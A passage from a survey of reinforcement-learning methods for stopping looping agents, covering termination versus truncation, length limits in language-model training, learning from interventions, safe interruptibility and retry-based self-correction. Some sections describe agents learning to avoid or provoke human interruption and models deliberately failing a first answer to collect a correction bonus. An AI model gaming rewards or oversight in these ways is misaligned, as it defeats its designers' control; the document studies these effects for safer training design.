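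Their central result is that the best policy under termination is also the best policy that obeys the constraint, but only if the reward for the final step is low enough. In the corridor, zero is low enough while the goal is within 46 steps. If the goal is farther away, the designer has to add a penalty as well as ending the episode.

### Ending with a probability

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk at a commanded speed while respecting dozens of limits on torque, contact force, posture and more. When any violation immediately ended the episode, the robot earned no reward at all, probably because an untrained robot always violates some limit. For this baseline, Chane-Sane and colleagues used their own learner, without the recurrent network that Sun and colleagues had found helpful.

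Their method, Constraints as Terminations, gives each violation a probability of ending the episode:

δ = max over limits i of pᵢ × min(cᵢ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1)

Here cᵢ is the size of the violation, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest probability that limit i can produce. The learner multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For limits that the robot must never break, pᵢ is 1. For the rest, pᵢ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that the lower values let the agent explore how to satisfy a limit and recover from a violation.

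In the corridor, giving each completed loop a small probability δ of ending the episode is enough to make walking to the goal better than looping. δ must exceed about 0.019 at γ = 0.95, or 0.077 at γ = 0.99. A small δ is enough because each loop risks the whole value of the goal for a reward of 1. The designer must still choose δ, but the range of safe values is wide.

On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned an average reward of 682.9 with this method and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. With a method that penalises violations, it earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time. On a real obstacle course, the robot succeeded in 79.4 percent of attempts.

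The robot often would not climb stairs sideways, though, and succeeded in only 42.5 percent of attempts. An agent that stands to lose positive reward can do well by avoiding risk. When Chane-Sane and colleagues also counted failure to follow the speed command as a violation, the success rate for climbing sideways rose to 85.0 percent, but the robot exceeded its torque limit more often.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying a penalty by 1 − δ shrinks it when the agent breaks a limit, and removes it when δ = 1. In the boat race, if stepping back off an arrow tile ended the episode with certainty, the agent would avoid even the usual penalty of 1 for that step. The paper avoids this problem by rewriting each penalty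 as a reward between zero and a fixed maximum, which is largest when the agent behaves well.

*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also stresses that limits with pᵢ below 1 are preferences, not guarantees. The best policy will break such a limit whenever the extra reward outweighs the risk of an early end, as an agent in the corridor would if δ were only 0.01. In the paper's simulations of a walking robot with an arm under lunar gravity, the method cut the time spent beyond these limits by up to a factor of ten compared with training without them, and the robot never broke the limits with pᵢ = 1. The paper notes that the formulation covers only special cases of constrained learning, though enough for most robot control.

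Constraints as Terminations and one of the algorithms that Milosevic and colleagues tested stop only the reward. The simulation continues, so the agent can gather experience of recovering from a violation. With the algorithm from Milosevic and colleagues, the largest humanoid, which has 90 muscles, matched human movement for 62.9 percent of its stride at its best, against 64.6 percent for a specialised method. It reached that point after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. However, stopping only the reward loses one advantage of ending the episode, because an agent that keeps looping still fills the training data with the loop.

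### When somebody else stops the agent

A designer may not be able to write down which repetitions should end an episode, even though a person watching would know when to intervene. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer who adds up hidden costs and becomes more likely to stop the agent as the total grows. If C is the total so far and b is the observer's tolerance, the probability of stopping at each step is 1/(1 + e^(b − C)). If b is 4 and each loop adds 1 to C, the probability is about 2 percent at the start, 50 percent after four loops and 88 percent after six.

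The agent never sees the costs, so it estimates them from when the observer did and did not stop it. It then includes the estimated total in its state and discounts future reward by the estimated chance that the episode will continue until that reward arrives.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game and in small versions of Atari games. In one driving task, the observer disliked the car collecting coins. In another, a model imitated five people who had stopped recorded drives when they felt continual discomfort. The table compares average rewards over five runs, excluding penalties.

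| Method | Coins | Human observers | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Standard learner, fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Learned costs and fixed penalty | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 5.1 |

Learned costs worked better than a fixed penalty in all four tasks. Adding a penalty to the learned costs helped in Space Invaders and hurt in Breakout, so its effect is hard to predict. Removing the survival-based discount lowered the learned-cost method's score in all four tasks, including a drop from 8.2 to 0.5 in Breakout.

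Tennenholtz and colleagues can say that avoiding termination and maximising reward are the same goal because all the rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1. If each step carried a large enough penalty, the two goals would conflict, and the agent could use its estimates of what annoys the observer to get itself stopped.

### Changing the value after the end

If the trouble comes from counting everything after the end as zero, the learner could use a different value. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, showed how strongly that zero can affect learning. The task was to balance a double pendulum, and the episode ended when it fell. With the usual positive rewards, a PPO-based learner scored 5,500.9. When Kobayashi made all rewards negative by subtracting 10 on every step, it learned to let the pendulum fall and scored 35.6.

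Kobayashi's correction keeps the learner's own estimate for the final state and subtracts a non-negative amount. This deduction depends on the gap between the estimates for the last two states, and on the gap between the estimate for the second-to-last state and the value of receiving the latest reward forever. At the setting Kobayashi used, with γ close to 1, the deduction is about an eighth of the sum of the two gaps. When little is changing, both gaps are small, so the deduction is small too. With this correction, the learner scored 6,019.9 under the negative rewards and 8,002.7 under the positive ones.

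A test on a real robot gave a similar result. Five linked joints hung from a bar and had to swing together, with a reward that was always negative. The episode ended if any motor drew more than one ampere. When the learner counted future reward after this emergency stop as zero, it learned to trigger the stop as fast as possible. When it treated the stop as an interruption and kept its own estimate of future reward, the robot repeated the fault without learning to avoid it. Only the corrected learner got the joints to swing together, though Kobayashi ran just three trials of each method. The correction is a heuristic, and it did worse than the usual zero in one simulated reaching task with negative rewards, probably because it made the agent explore too much.

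Kobayashi remarks that adding a constant to every reward should leave the best policy unchanged, citing the theorem on potential-based shaping. That is true only if the last step is also adjusted. Subtracting 0.5 per step at γ = 0.95 is equivalent to shaping with a potential of 10 in every ordinary state. The potential has to be zero at the end, so the final step would have to subtract 10 instead of 0.5. In the corridor, this adjustment makes every return 10 lower than it would be with no step cost, and the minimum probability of success at which the agent should try for the goal falls from 0.63 back to 0.12.

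Another proposal is to use demonstrations to learn what value to assign after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic does this by adding a final state that continues to give a learned reward. Jena and colleagues found that their version of it solved the empty room every time but succeeded in only 26 percent of episodes when the agent had to choose the red door out of four. They had predicted this because the method gives the same reward after every ending, whether the agent succeeded or failed.

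The corridor's designer can apply the final loss of 10 only when the agent exits by looping. That exit is then worth −9.05, while the goal is still worth 5.88. The agent should then head for the goal if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of reaching it.

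## Cutting an episode short without marking it as the end

A designer can stop a looping agent by truncating the episode, which resets the environment without marking the last state as terminal. The learner still counts the estimated value of the steps that would have followed. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library that gives reinforcement-learning environments a standard interface, with separate signals for termination and truncation. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them.

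After the last step, a bootstrapping learner adjusts its estimate towards the reward r alone if the signal is termination. If the signal is truncation, the target is r + γV(s′), as after any ordinary step.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would make it crash moments later, since nothing after the line matters. Treating the finish as truncation instead teaches the agent to drive as though the race would continue, so it earns less over the fixed laps but drives more safely towards the end.

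If termination depends on the state the agent has reached and truncation depends on time, a rule that cuts an episode when the agent repeats itself fits neither definition neatly. The designer therefore has to choose whether the learning target includes the estimated value of rewards after the cutoff.

### A truncated loop keeps its value

Suppose the program cuts the corridor's episode each time the agent returns to A from the side cell, with γ = 0.95.

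| On the return to A | Target for that move | Value of looping, from A | Best policy from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode continues | 1 + 0.95 × V(A) | 9.74 | Loop forever |
| Truncation | 1 + 0.95 × V(A) | 9.74 | Loop forever |
| Termination | 1 | 0.95 | Walk to the goal |

Under truncation, the estimate for A settles where V(A) = 0.95 × (1 + 0.95 × V(A)), which again gives 9.74. The agent never completes a second loop within an episode, yet it values A as if it could loop forever. Any penalty the designer subtracts for each loop therefore still has to exceed 0.16.

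Truncation changes the data the agent gathers, but not whether the goal is worth more than the loop. If every episode starts at A, even the data change little, so starting episodes in random cells would help more. At γ = 0.9, where the goal is worth more, an agent that often starts near the goal would soon find it and learn to walk there from A.

At γ = 0.95, random starts could mislead the designer. Walking to the goal is worth more than going back to loop if the agent is in one of the three cells nearest the goal, but looping is worth more if it is in A or the cell beside it. If episodes start equally often in A and the four plain cells, a fully trained agent reaches the goal in 60 percent of episodes, but never from A.

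### One time limit, three policies

Most training programs cut episodes at a time limit, and many learners have treated that cut as a real ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the consequences in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps from a random starting cell. They trained three agents by Q-learning, with γ = 0.99:

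- The standard agent treated the time limit as termination and could not see how much time remained. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.
- The time-aware agent also treated the limit as termination, but it could see the remaining time. It went to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stood still.
- The third agent treated the limit as truncation. It always headed for the larger reward, however far away it was.

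The time-aware agent's policy is right if the task really lasts three steps, while the third agent's is right if the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience.

The standard agent's policy suits neither task because its targets conflict. The same move from the same cell sometimes has a target of r and sometimes r + γV(s′), depending on the time remaining, which the agent cannot see. The learner averages the two. Away from the goals, a third of the standard agent's moves are the last in their episode, so it multiplies the next cell's value by 2/3 × 0.99 = 0.66 instead of 0.99. By this formula, the reward of 50 is worth only about 6.9 from five steps away, compared with about 43 with truncation. The reward of 20 is worth 19 from one step away.

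A hidden time limit can therefore act like a lower discount factor and accidentally stop an agent from looping. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, suppose each step has a 2 percent chance of ending the episode and the learner treats that as termination. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93, just low enough that reaching the goal is worth more than looping. If the designer later corrects the target or stops cutting episodes short, looping becomes the best policy again.

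Pardo and colleagues found a similar contrast in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance in a leap that would have ended in a fall. An agent trained with truncation on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. One agent trained without either correction and without discounting stayed in place and collected the bonus for remaining upright.

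Truncation also helped with a task that has no natural end, in which a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests lasting 1,000 steps, the agent trained with truncation reached far more targets than the standard agent.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm on simulated walking bodies, averaging ten runs for each condition. Truncation greatly improved results for Ant and HalfCheetah, the bodies that reached the time limit most easily.

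Pardo and colleagues recommend truncation for any cut that the environment does not cause, which would include cuts made by a designer's loop detector. But their argument is about estimating values correctly, and a loop that collects reward is valuable under the reward as written. Termination discourages the loop because it gives the learner a deliberately wrong value for what would follow.

Truncation also depends on the quality of the learner's value estimates. If short episodes always begin in the same place, the agent may never visit the states whose values it needs, so Pardo and colleagues advise varying the starting state. A learner that reuses old experience has another reason to handle cuts correctly, because the places where it runs out of time change as it learns, and old records contain endings that no longer match its behaviour. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, storing more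 experience slowed learning badly when the limit was treated as termination, but made almost no difference when it was treated as truncation.

### Learners that have no value estimate

GRPO has no V(s′) to add when the program stops an episode early, so the episode's total reward is whatever the agent has earned by then.

The same cut can therefore change which behaviour GRPO favours in the corridor without changing which one a bootstrapping learner favours. Without discounting, looping for 50 steps earns 25 and reaching the goal earns 10, so GRPO favours looping. If the program cuts each episode at the first completed loop, looping earns only 1. In a group with three such episodes and one that reaches the goal, each looping episode has an advantage of about −0.58 and the goal episode has about 1.73.

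The designer can instead leave the cut episodes out of the update, so that training neither rewards nor discourages their moves. If all four episodes loop, the model learns nothing from the group.

This choice matters in training language models to reason, because the program has to limit the length of each answer. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, notes that trainers usually penalise answers that hit the limit. This can punish sound reasoning for being long. But the report also found that very long answers often contained gibberish or repeated words, so a penalty may be deserved.

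*DAPO* tested leaving answers cut off by the length limit out of the training loss, which it calls overlong filtering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this with a mask m, which is 1 if the model finished the answer and 0 if the limit cut it off. The training loss is then averaged over only the tokens of answers with m = 1. The mask alone does not remove a cut-off answer's score from the group average. If the program calculates that average before applying the mask, a low score for the cut-off answer still raises the advantages of the others.

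The report's second technique, soft overlong punishment, reduces the reward gradually as an answer approaches the length limit. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so an 18,432-token one earns 0.5.

*DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model and measured its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30. Filtering raised this to 36, a change to GRPO's limits on each update raised it to 38, and soft punishment raised it to 41. Two further changes brought the score to 50. Each technique was added to the previous ones, so these figures do not compare filtering and soft punishment on equal terms.

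One of the later changes affects how strongly training penalizes repetitive text. GRPO first averages the loss within each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. It therefore penalizes each token in a long run of repetition only lightly. *DAPO* weighted every token equally, which added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

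### When to leave out an answer that hits the limit

Later experiments suggest that the better choice depends on why answers reach the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics while raising the limit in four stages. At about 8,000 tokens, some 30 percent of answers initially ran over, and leaving them out worked clearly better than penalising them. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising them worked better, as these scores from the last stage show:

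| Test | Left out, 32K answers | Penalised, 32K answers | Left out, 64K answers | Penalised, 64K answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The column headings give the maximum answer length during testing. The differences on AIME are small, given that sampling alone gives the AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of about 0.7. The gap on the newer set of programming problems is clearer. Penalised models also wrote more concisely and kept their lead when allowed longer answers. This contradicts an earlier claim by the DeepCoder model's developers that filtering helps models make use of a higher limit.

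*Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for language models, offers an explanation based on the kind of answers each token limit tends to cut off. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many of the cut answers were long but soundly reasoned, and filtering them out helped considerably. With a limit of 20,000, the cut answers were more often repetitive or failed to end, and filtering them out brought little benefit.

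In the same experiments, among models that had already learned to follow instructions, the share of overlong answers that repeated themselves without stopping rose during ordinary training but fell and stayed low with filtering. This seems to count against penalties, and *Part I* suggests that filtering helps a model learn when an answer is complete. But the share could also fall if the model produced more long answers without repetition and the same number of loops, so the result does not establish that filtering prevents looping.

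*VL Norm* (2025) tested both techniques on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and neither helped a 3-billion-parameter model. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because running over the limit no longer brought a penalty. Soft punishment led to the shortest, which restricted the model's exploration. Its penalty covered the last 2,048 tokens before the limit. If the limit was the usual 3,072 for that model, the penalty began a third of the way to the limit, compared with four-fifths in *DAPO*. Soft punishment may therefore have done poorly because the penalty began unusually early.

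A designer who can recognise repeated text could instead penalise the repetition and leave out other answers that hit the limit. This would separate loops from unfinished reasoning, but it would still be difficult to distinguish repetition from useful backtracking.

### Emergency stops as truncation

People who supervise robots often intervene only when something goes wrong. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied agents that learn from such emergency stops without seeing the task's reward. Each agent begins with a prior policy, typically learned by imitating an expert, that is useful but imperfect. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), trains the agent to maximise the discounted sum of

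−φ − ωD

Here φ is the probability that the supervisor stops the agent at that step, D measures how far the agent's action probabilities differ from the prior policy's, and ω weights that difference. The agent should therefore avoid stops while otherwise behaving much as it did before.

Recording a stop as a termination can change an agent's behavior even when the stop carries no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The agent had no new reward to learn from, so it should have kept its prior policy. Instead, it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that termination took away all the reward the agent could still have collected, and that this loss outweighed the pull toward the prior policy.

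That explanation requires the learner to place a positive value on continuing. In the exact objective with no penalty for stops, the prior policy scores zero from every state and any other policy scores zero or less, so ending the episode loses no value. But the learner in the experiment was an approximation that simplified the prior policy's action probabilities and automatically adjusted a bonus for varied actions, which could have made continuing valuable. Termination can evidently act as a strong hidden penalty, but its strength probably depends on such details.

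Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as truncation and add an explicit penalty. If e is 1 when the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise, the target changes from −e to −e + γV(s′). The designer can now choose the size of the penalty, which no longer includes the whole value of the lost future. They report that RIFT succeeded in 99 percent of episodes in one set of Lunar Lander tests with this target. The failed termination test had no explicit penalty, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the target.

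### Many ways to avoid being stopped

Even with the right target, an agent that learns to avoid stops may not complete its task. To show why, Pronovost and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. The expected rate of stops is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest stops fill one face of the polytope, which may be a single corner.

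The number of policies that avoid all stops depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, almost any policy that avoids that action qualifies, including many that never complete the task.

In the corridor too, penalising one loop leaves the agent free to adopt another. Suppose a supervisor stops the agent only when it returns from the side cell, and the agent's sole aim is to avoid being stopped. The agent then scores equally well by walking to the goal or by pacing between two plain cells.

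In Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues used a rule that stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. They compared RIFT with RLIF, an earlier method by Luo and colleagues that trains the agent only to avoid interventions. The RLIF agent avoided the stops by keeping the craft away from the ground, while the RIFT agent learned to land. In HalfCheetah, the RLIF agent bounced and moved forward slowly, and the RIFT agent ran faster.

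The prior policy accounts for the difference. Among policies that avoid stops, RLIF does not distinguish those that complete the task from those that don't, so it favours varied actions. RIFT favours actions that the prior policy would probably have taken, so it can work even when stops provide little information about the task. When the supervisor reacted immediately, RLIF landed successfully in 62 percent of episodes and RIFT in 99 percent. With a delay of 32 steps, which makes it hard to tell what caused a stop, RLIF's success rate fell to 1 percent and RIFT's remained at 99 percent.

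RIFT's performance depends on the prior policy. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it a prior policy trained only to avoid stops, which succeeded almost half the time, RIFT brought no meaningful improvement. They also proved that if several patterns of behaviour are tied for the fewest stops, no rule for choosing among them is best for every possible task. RIFT can also fail where the supervisor's rule has gaps. When the rule considered only horizontal movement, some of RIFT's craft crashed into the ground.

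All the supervisors were simulated, and most used a trained expert policy to judge the agent's actions. Human supervisors may be less consistent, although RIFT tolerated many missed stops. Unnecessary stops did more harm because they also prevented the agent from seeing the rest of the episode. When such stops interrupted 99 percent of otherwise successful episodes, RIFT's success rate fell to 61 percent, about the same as RLIF's.

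In another test, the rule stopped even some of the expert's landings. RIFT agents then learned to descend more slowly than the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back to try again after missing the landing area.

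## Letting the agent try again

A designer can also let a looping agent try again, but the agent can choose differently only if it remembers the failed attempt, acts with some randomness or gets a training update before the retry.

Retries come in three main designs. A rewind returns the agent to a state before the loop, within the same episode. A fresh episode restarts the task. Multi-attempt scoring allows several attempts but counts only the last or the best.

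What the agent learns depends on whether the failed attempt's reward and time still count. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 8.15. The table lists the return for looping once and then walking to the goal.

| Design | Reward from the loop | Time lost | Loop once, then the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind to A | Kept | Counts | 8.30 | Loop forever |
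| Rewind to A | Cancelled | Counts | 7.35 | Walk to the goal |
| Rewind to A | Cancelled | Refunded | 8.15 | Either |
| Fresh episode, next one weighted by 0.6 | Kept | Counts only through the weight | 5.84 | Walk to the goal |
| Only the last attempt counts | Ignored | Ignored | 8.15 | Either |

Rewinding the agent to A doesn't fix the problem if the agent keeps the loop's reward, because the loop already ends in A. If the designer cancels the reward, only the delay deters the agent, and at γ = 0.99 that delay reduces its return by just 0.19.

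The weight of 0.6 comes from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, LaMer, gives a language model up to three episodes at a task and credits early moves with a share of the reward from later episodes. In the corridor, a weight above about 0.88 would make it worthwhile for the agent to use its first episode on the loop.

### What an interruption teaches the agent

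Sometimes a person stops the agent and moves it out of trouble. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

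Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the agent takes imposed actions instead of choosing its own. They call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns to act as would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. The probability of interruption must start below 1 and rise only gradually, or the agent may never explore enough.

They proved that Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. After each move, Q-learning adjusts its estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be imposed on it.

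Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and γ = 0.5. An agent that always takes the better action passes through both states and earns 1 per step, for a value of 2. An agent that stays in the first state earns 0.9 per step, for a value of 1.8. If people interrupt the agent in the second state at least half the time and force an action that earns nothing, the value of the better policy falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

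Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible. After an interruption, its update must use an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be changed as easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, among those that need a modification to be safely interruptible.

Safe interruptibility does not fix a loop that earns reward, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct. If an operator often forced a Q-learning agent in the corridor forward from A, the agent would still turn back from the next cell, because looping earns more reward from there than walking on.

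If the operator intervened almost every time, Sarsa would learn to walk on, because turning back would only waste time. But at A it would still rate the side cell (8.30) higher than the step forward (8.15), so it would start looping again once the operator left.

### Ways of getting back

Returning an agent to a chosen state also lets it practise parts of the task that it rarely reaches. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm that keeps an archive of distinct game states and the routes to them. The algorithm picks a state, returns to it without taking random actions, and explores from there. A second phase turns the best routes into a robust policy.

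*TopoExplore* (2026) explains that returning the agent to an earlier state by restoring a saved simulator state uses no steps, while replaying a route of ℓ steps in an episode of T steps leaves only T − ℓ for exploring. Like other aids to exploration, these methods would not remove a loop that earns reward.

A physical robot has no saved state to restore. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do the task and another to bring the robot back to its starting point. The program aborts the attempt if the second policy's value estimate indicates that the robot is about to enter a state it could not return from.

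In their experiments, this greatly reduced manual resets and also reduced unsafe actions that led to irreversible states. The agent learned to recover, and the aborts limited its risks from the first attempt onward. However, the aborts would not stop the corridor's loop, because the agent can always get back from the side cell.

### Agents that decide when to rewind

In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to choose when to rewind and how far. Before each rewind, the model writes a short note about the branch it is abandoning, which it keeps after the program restores the earlier state. Each trial allows 60 model calls, including those for notes, and calls made before a rewind still count.

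In this method, called ReTRAIL, the moves on an abandoned branch keep the reward they earned, but their return counts only rewards earned before the rewind. The agent therefore cannot build up a large return by collecting the same reward again after each rewind. The drawback is that the decision to rewind gets no direct credit for what follows. Ye and colleagues instead train the notes, with a reward equal to the progress made after the rewind minus the progress made on the abandoned branch.

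They compared ReTRAIL with other training methods on two puzzle games, MineSweeper and Sokoban, and two sets of text-based tasks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Training method | One attempt, no rewinding | One attempt, rewinding allowed | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| GiGPO | 71.0 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LaMer | 67.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 |
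| ReTRAIL | 71.2 | 76.8 | 89.7 |

Agents trained with GRPO or GiGPO scored slightly lower when they were allowed to rewind, so agents apparently have to learn how to use rewinding. ReTRAIL's agent did learn to recover. When it couldn't rewind, it still did about as well as GiGPO's agent, which gives no sign that it had become careless. But that test doesn't measure whether the agent takes more risks when it knows it can go back.

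LaMer's results look more like a trade-off. Its agent succeeded less often than GiGPO's on a single attempt in all four environments, but more often in three of them with up to three attempts. Jiang and colleagues designed LaMer to encourage exploration in early episodes, and giving later episodes more weight encourages more exploration.

ReTRAIL's biggest gain from extra attempts came in MineSweeper, where success rose from 63.5 to 95.3 percent. An agent that uncovers a mine can avoid it next time, so information from earlier attempts may account for much of this gain. The notes also helped, since success with three attempts was only 69.7 percent when the model kept the raw record of the abandoned branch instead of a note.

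Rewinding can also work without further training. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to review the agent's progress, with repeated actions, steps with no effect and cycles of states as warning signs. If the review leads to a rewind, the program looks for the latest saved state without the obstacle, to preserve as much progress as possible. This method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

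The agent's memory has to distinguish lasting facts from facts that the rewind has undone. An agent that picked up a key in the abandoned attempt should remember where the key was but not assume it still has the key. Yu and colleagues therefore store knowledge about the environment separately from the agent's current situation. *AgentRewind* (2026) also combines a restored environment and context with a memory of earlier attempts.

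A retry may not help, even when a reflection guides it. In *R³L* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model earned a higher reward on its retry than on its first attempt 73.9 percent of the time in ALFWorld, but only 36.5 percent in WebShop. According to the paper, additional training on verified corrections kept the model from getting worse at retries.

### Learning to correct an answer

A language model can retry by revising its own answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding only the second answer did not teach a model to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which can earn as much reward on the training problems as correcting a mistake.

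SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards the model's second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second answer's reward, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers, respectively, are correct and 0 if they are wrong.

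On mathematics problems, asking the original model to check its work lowered its accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. After training with SCoRe, accuracy rose from 60.0 percent on the first answer to 64.4 percent on the second. The model had mainly learned not to change correct answers. It replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 1.4 percent of problems, down from 15.8 percent, but corrected a wrong answer on 5.8 percent, up only slightly from 4.6 percent.

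The evidence of recovery was clearer in programming. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model trained with SCoRe got 52.4 percent of its first answers right, slightly less than the original model's 53.7 percent. It got 64.6 percent of its second answers right, compared with 56.7 percent for the original.

### When failing first earns more

SCoRe's bonus could give a model a reason to fail on purpose. Two correct answers earn 1 + 1 = 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so failing first earns more in total. With α = 10, it earns 11 instead of 2.

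The bonus resembles potential-based shaping with αr as an answer's potential, but it leaves out the αr₁ that a correct first answer would earn under that method. If the bonus included this term, a correct first answer would always raise the total by 1.

The incentive to give a wrong first answer deliberately matters only if training credits the first answer with the bonus. Kumar and colleagues attach the bonus to the second answer. Their model's first answers to the mathematics problems also improved, so it did not learn to get those wrong deliberately.

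Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they observed an exploit in their own code, where a model could earn more reward by making its first answer worse so that it had something to correct.

In one method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges that argument and answers again. A correct first answer earns 1. A correct final answer also earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the counterargument's answer were wrong. A model that recovers after two wrong answers earns a total of 2, the same as one whose first and final answers are both correct. The trained models recovered from two wrong answers only about 4 percent of the time, so failing deliberately would have reduced their reward.

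Average accuracy on first answers rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Abbasloo and Cheng treat this rise only as a check against the exploit, since other training methods also raised first-answer accuracy.

Their method mostly taught the models to keep correct answers. When another model argued for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B ended on the right one 88.9 percent of the time, up from 53.3 percent before training. But when the other model was right and Qwen3-8B was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53.3 percent of the time, down from 84.1 percent.

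### Credit for each attempt

Crediting each attempt separately removes the reward for failing first. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson et al., 2026) lets a model retry after a wrong answer during training, with the failed answer still in its prompt. The objective is to minimise the expected number of failures before the first success.

Suppose a model gives four first answers, one of them correct, then retries the other three and gets one right. Two of the four sequences of attempts have now succeeded. If training gives each sequence a single reward for eventual success, GRPO assigns an advantage of 1 to every answer in the successful sequences, including the wrong answer that came before the correct retry.

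ReAPO compares all seven answers individually. It gives both correct answers an advantage of about 1.58 and each wrong answer about −0.63, so the successful retry no longer makes the failure before it more likely.

The derivation assumes that the chance of later success depends on the fact that an earlier answer was wrong, but not on what that answer said. Dao and colleagues call this assumption overly conservative, because a model that knows its answer was wrong will probably try something different.

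On first answers, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 13.7 percent on AIME 2024 with ReAPO and 11.5 percent with ordinary GRPO. On MATH-500, the scores were 72.9 and 72.0 percent. These modest gains show that a model can train with retries without learning to rely on the second attempt.

*Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a side effect of separate credit. As first answers improve, fewer problems reach a second attempt, so correction has less and less influence on training. The paper compensates by giving later attempts more weight.

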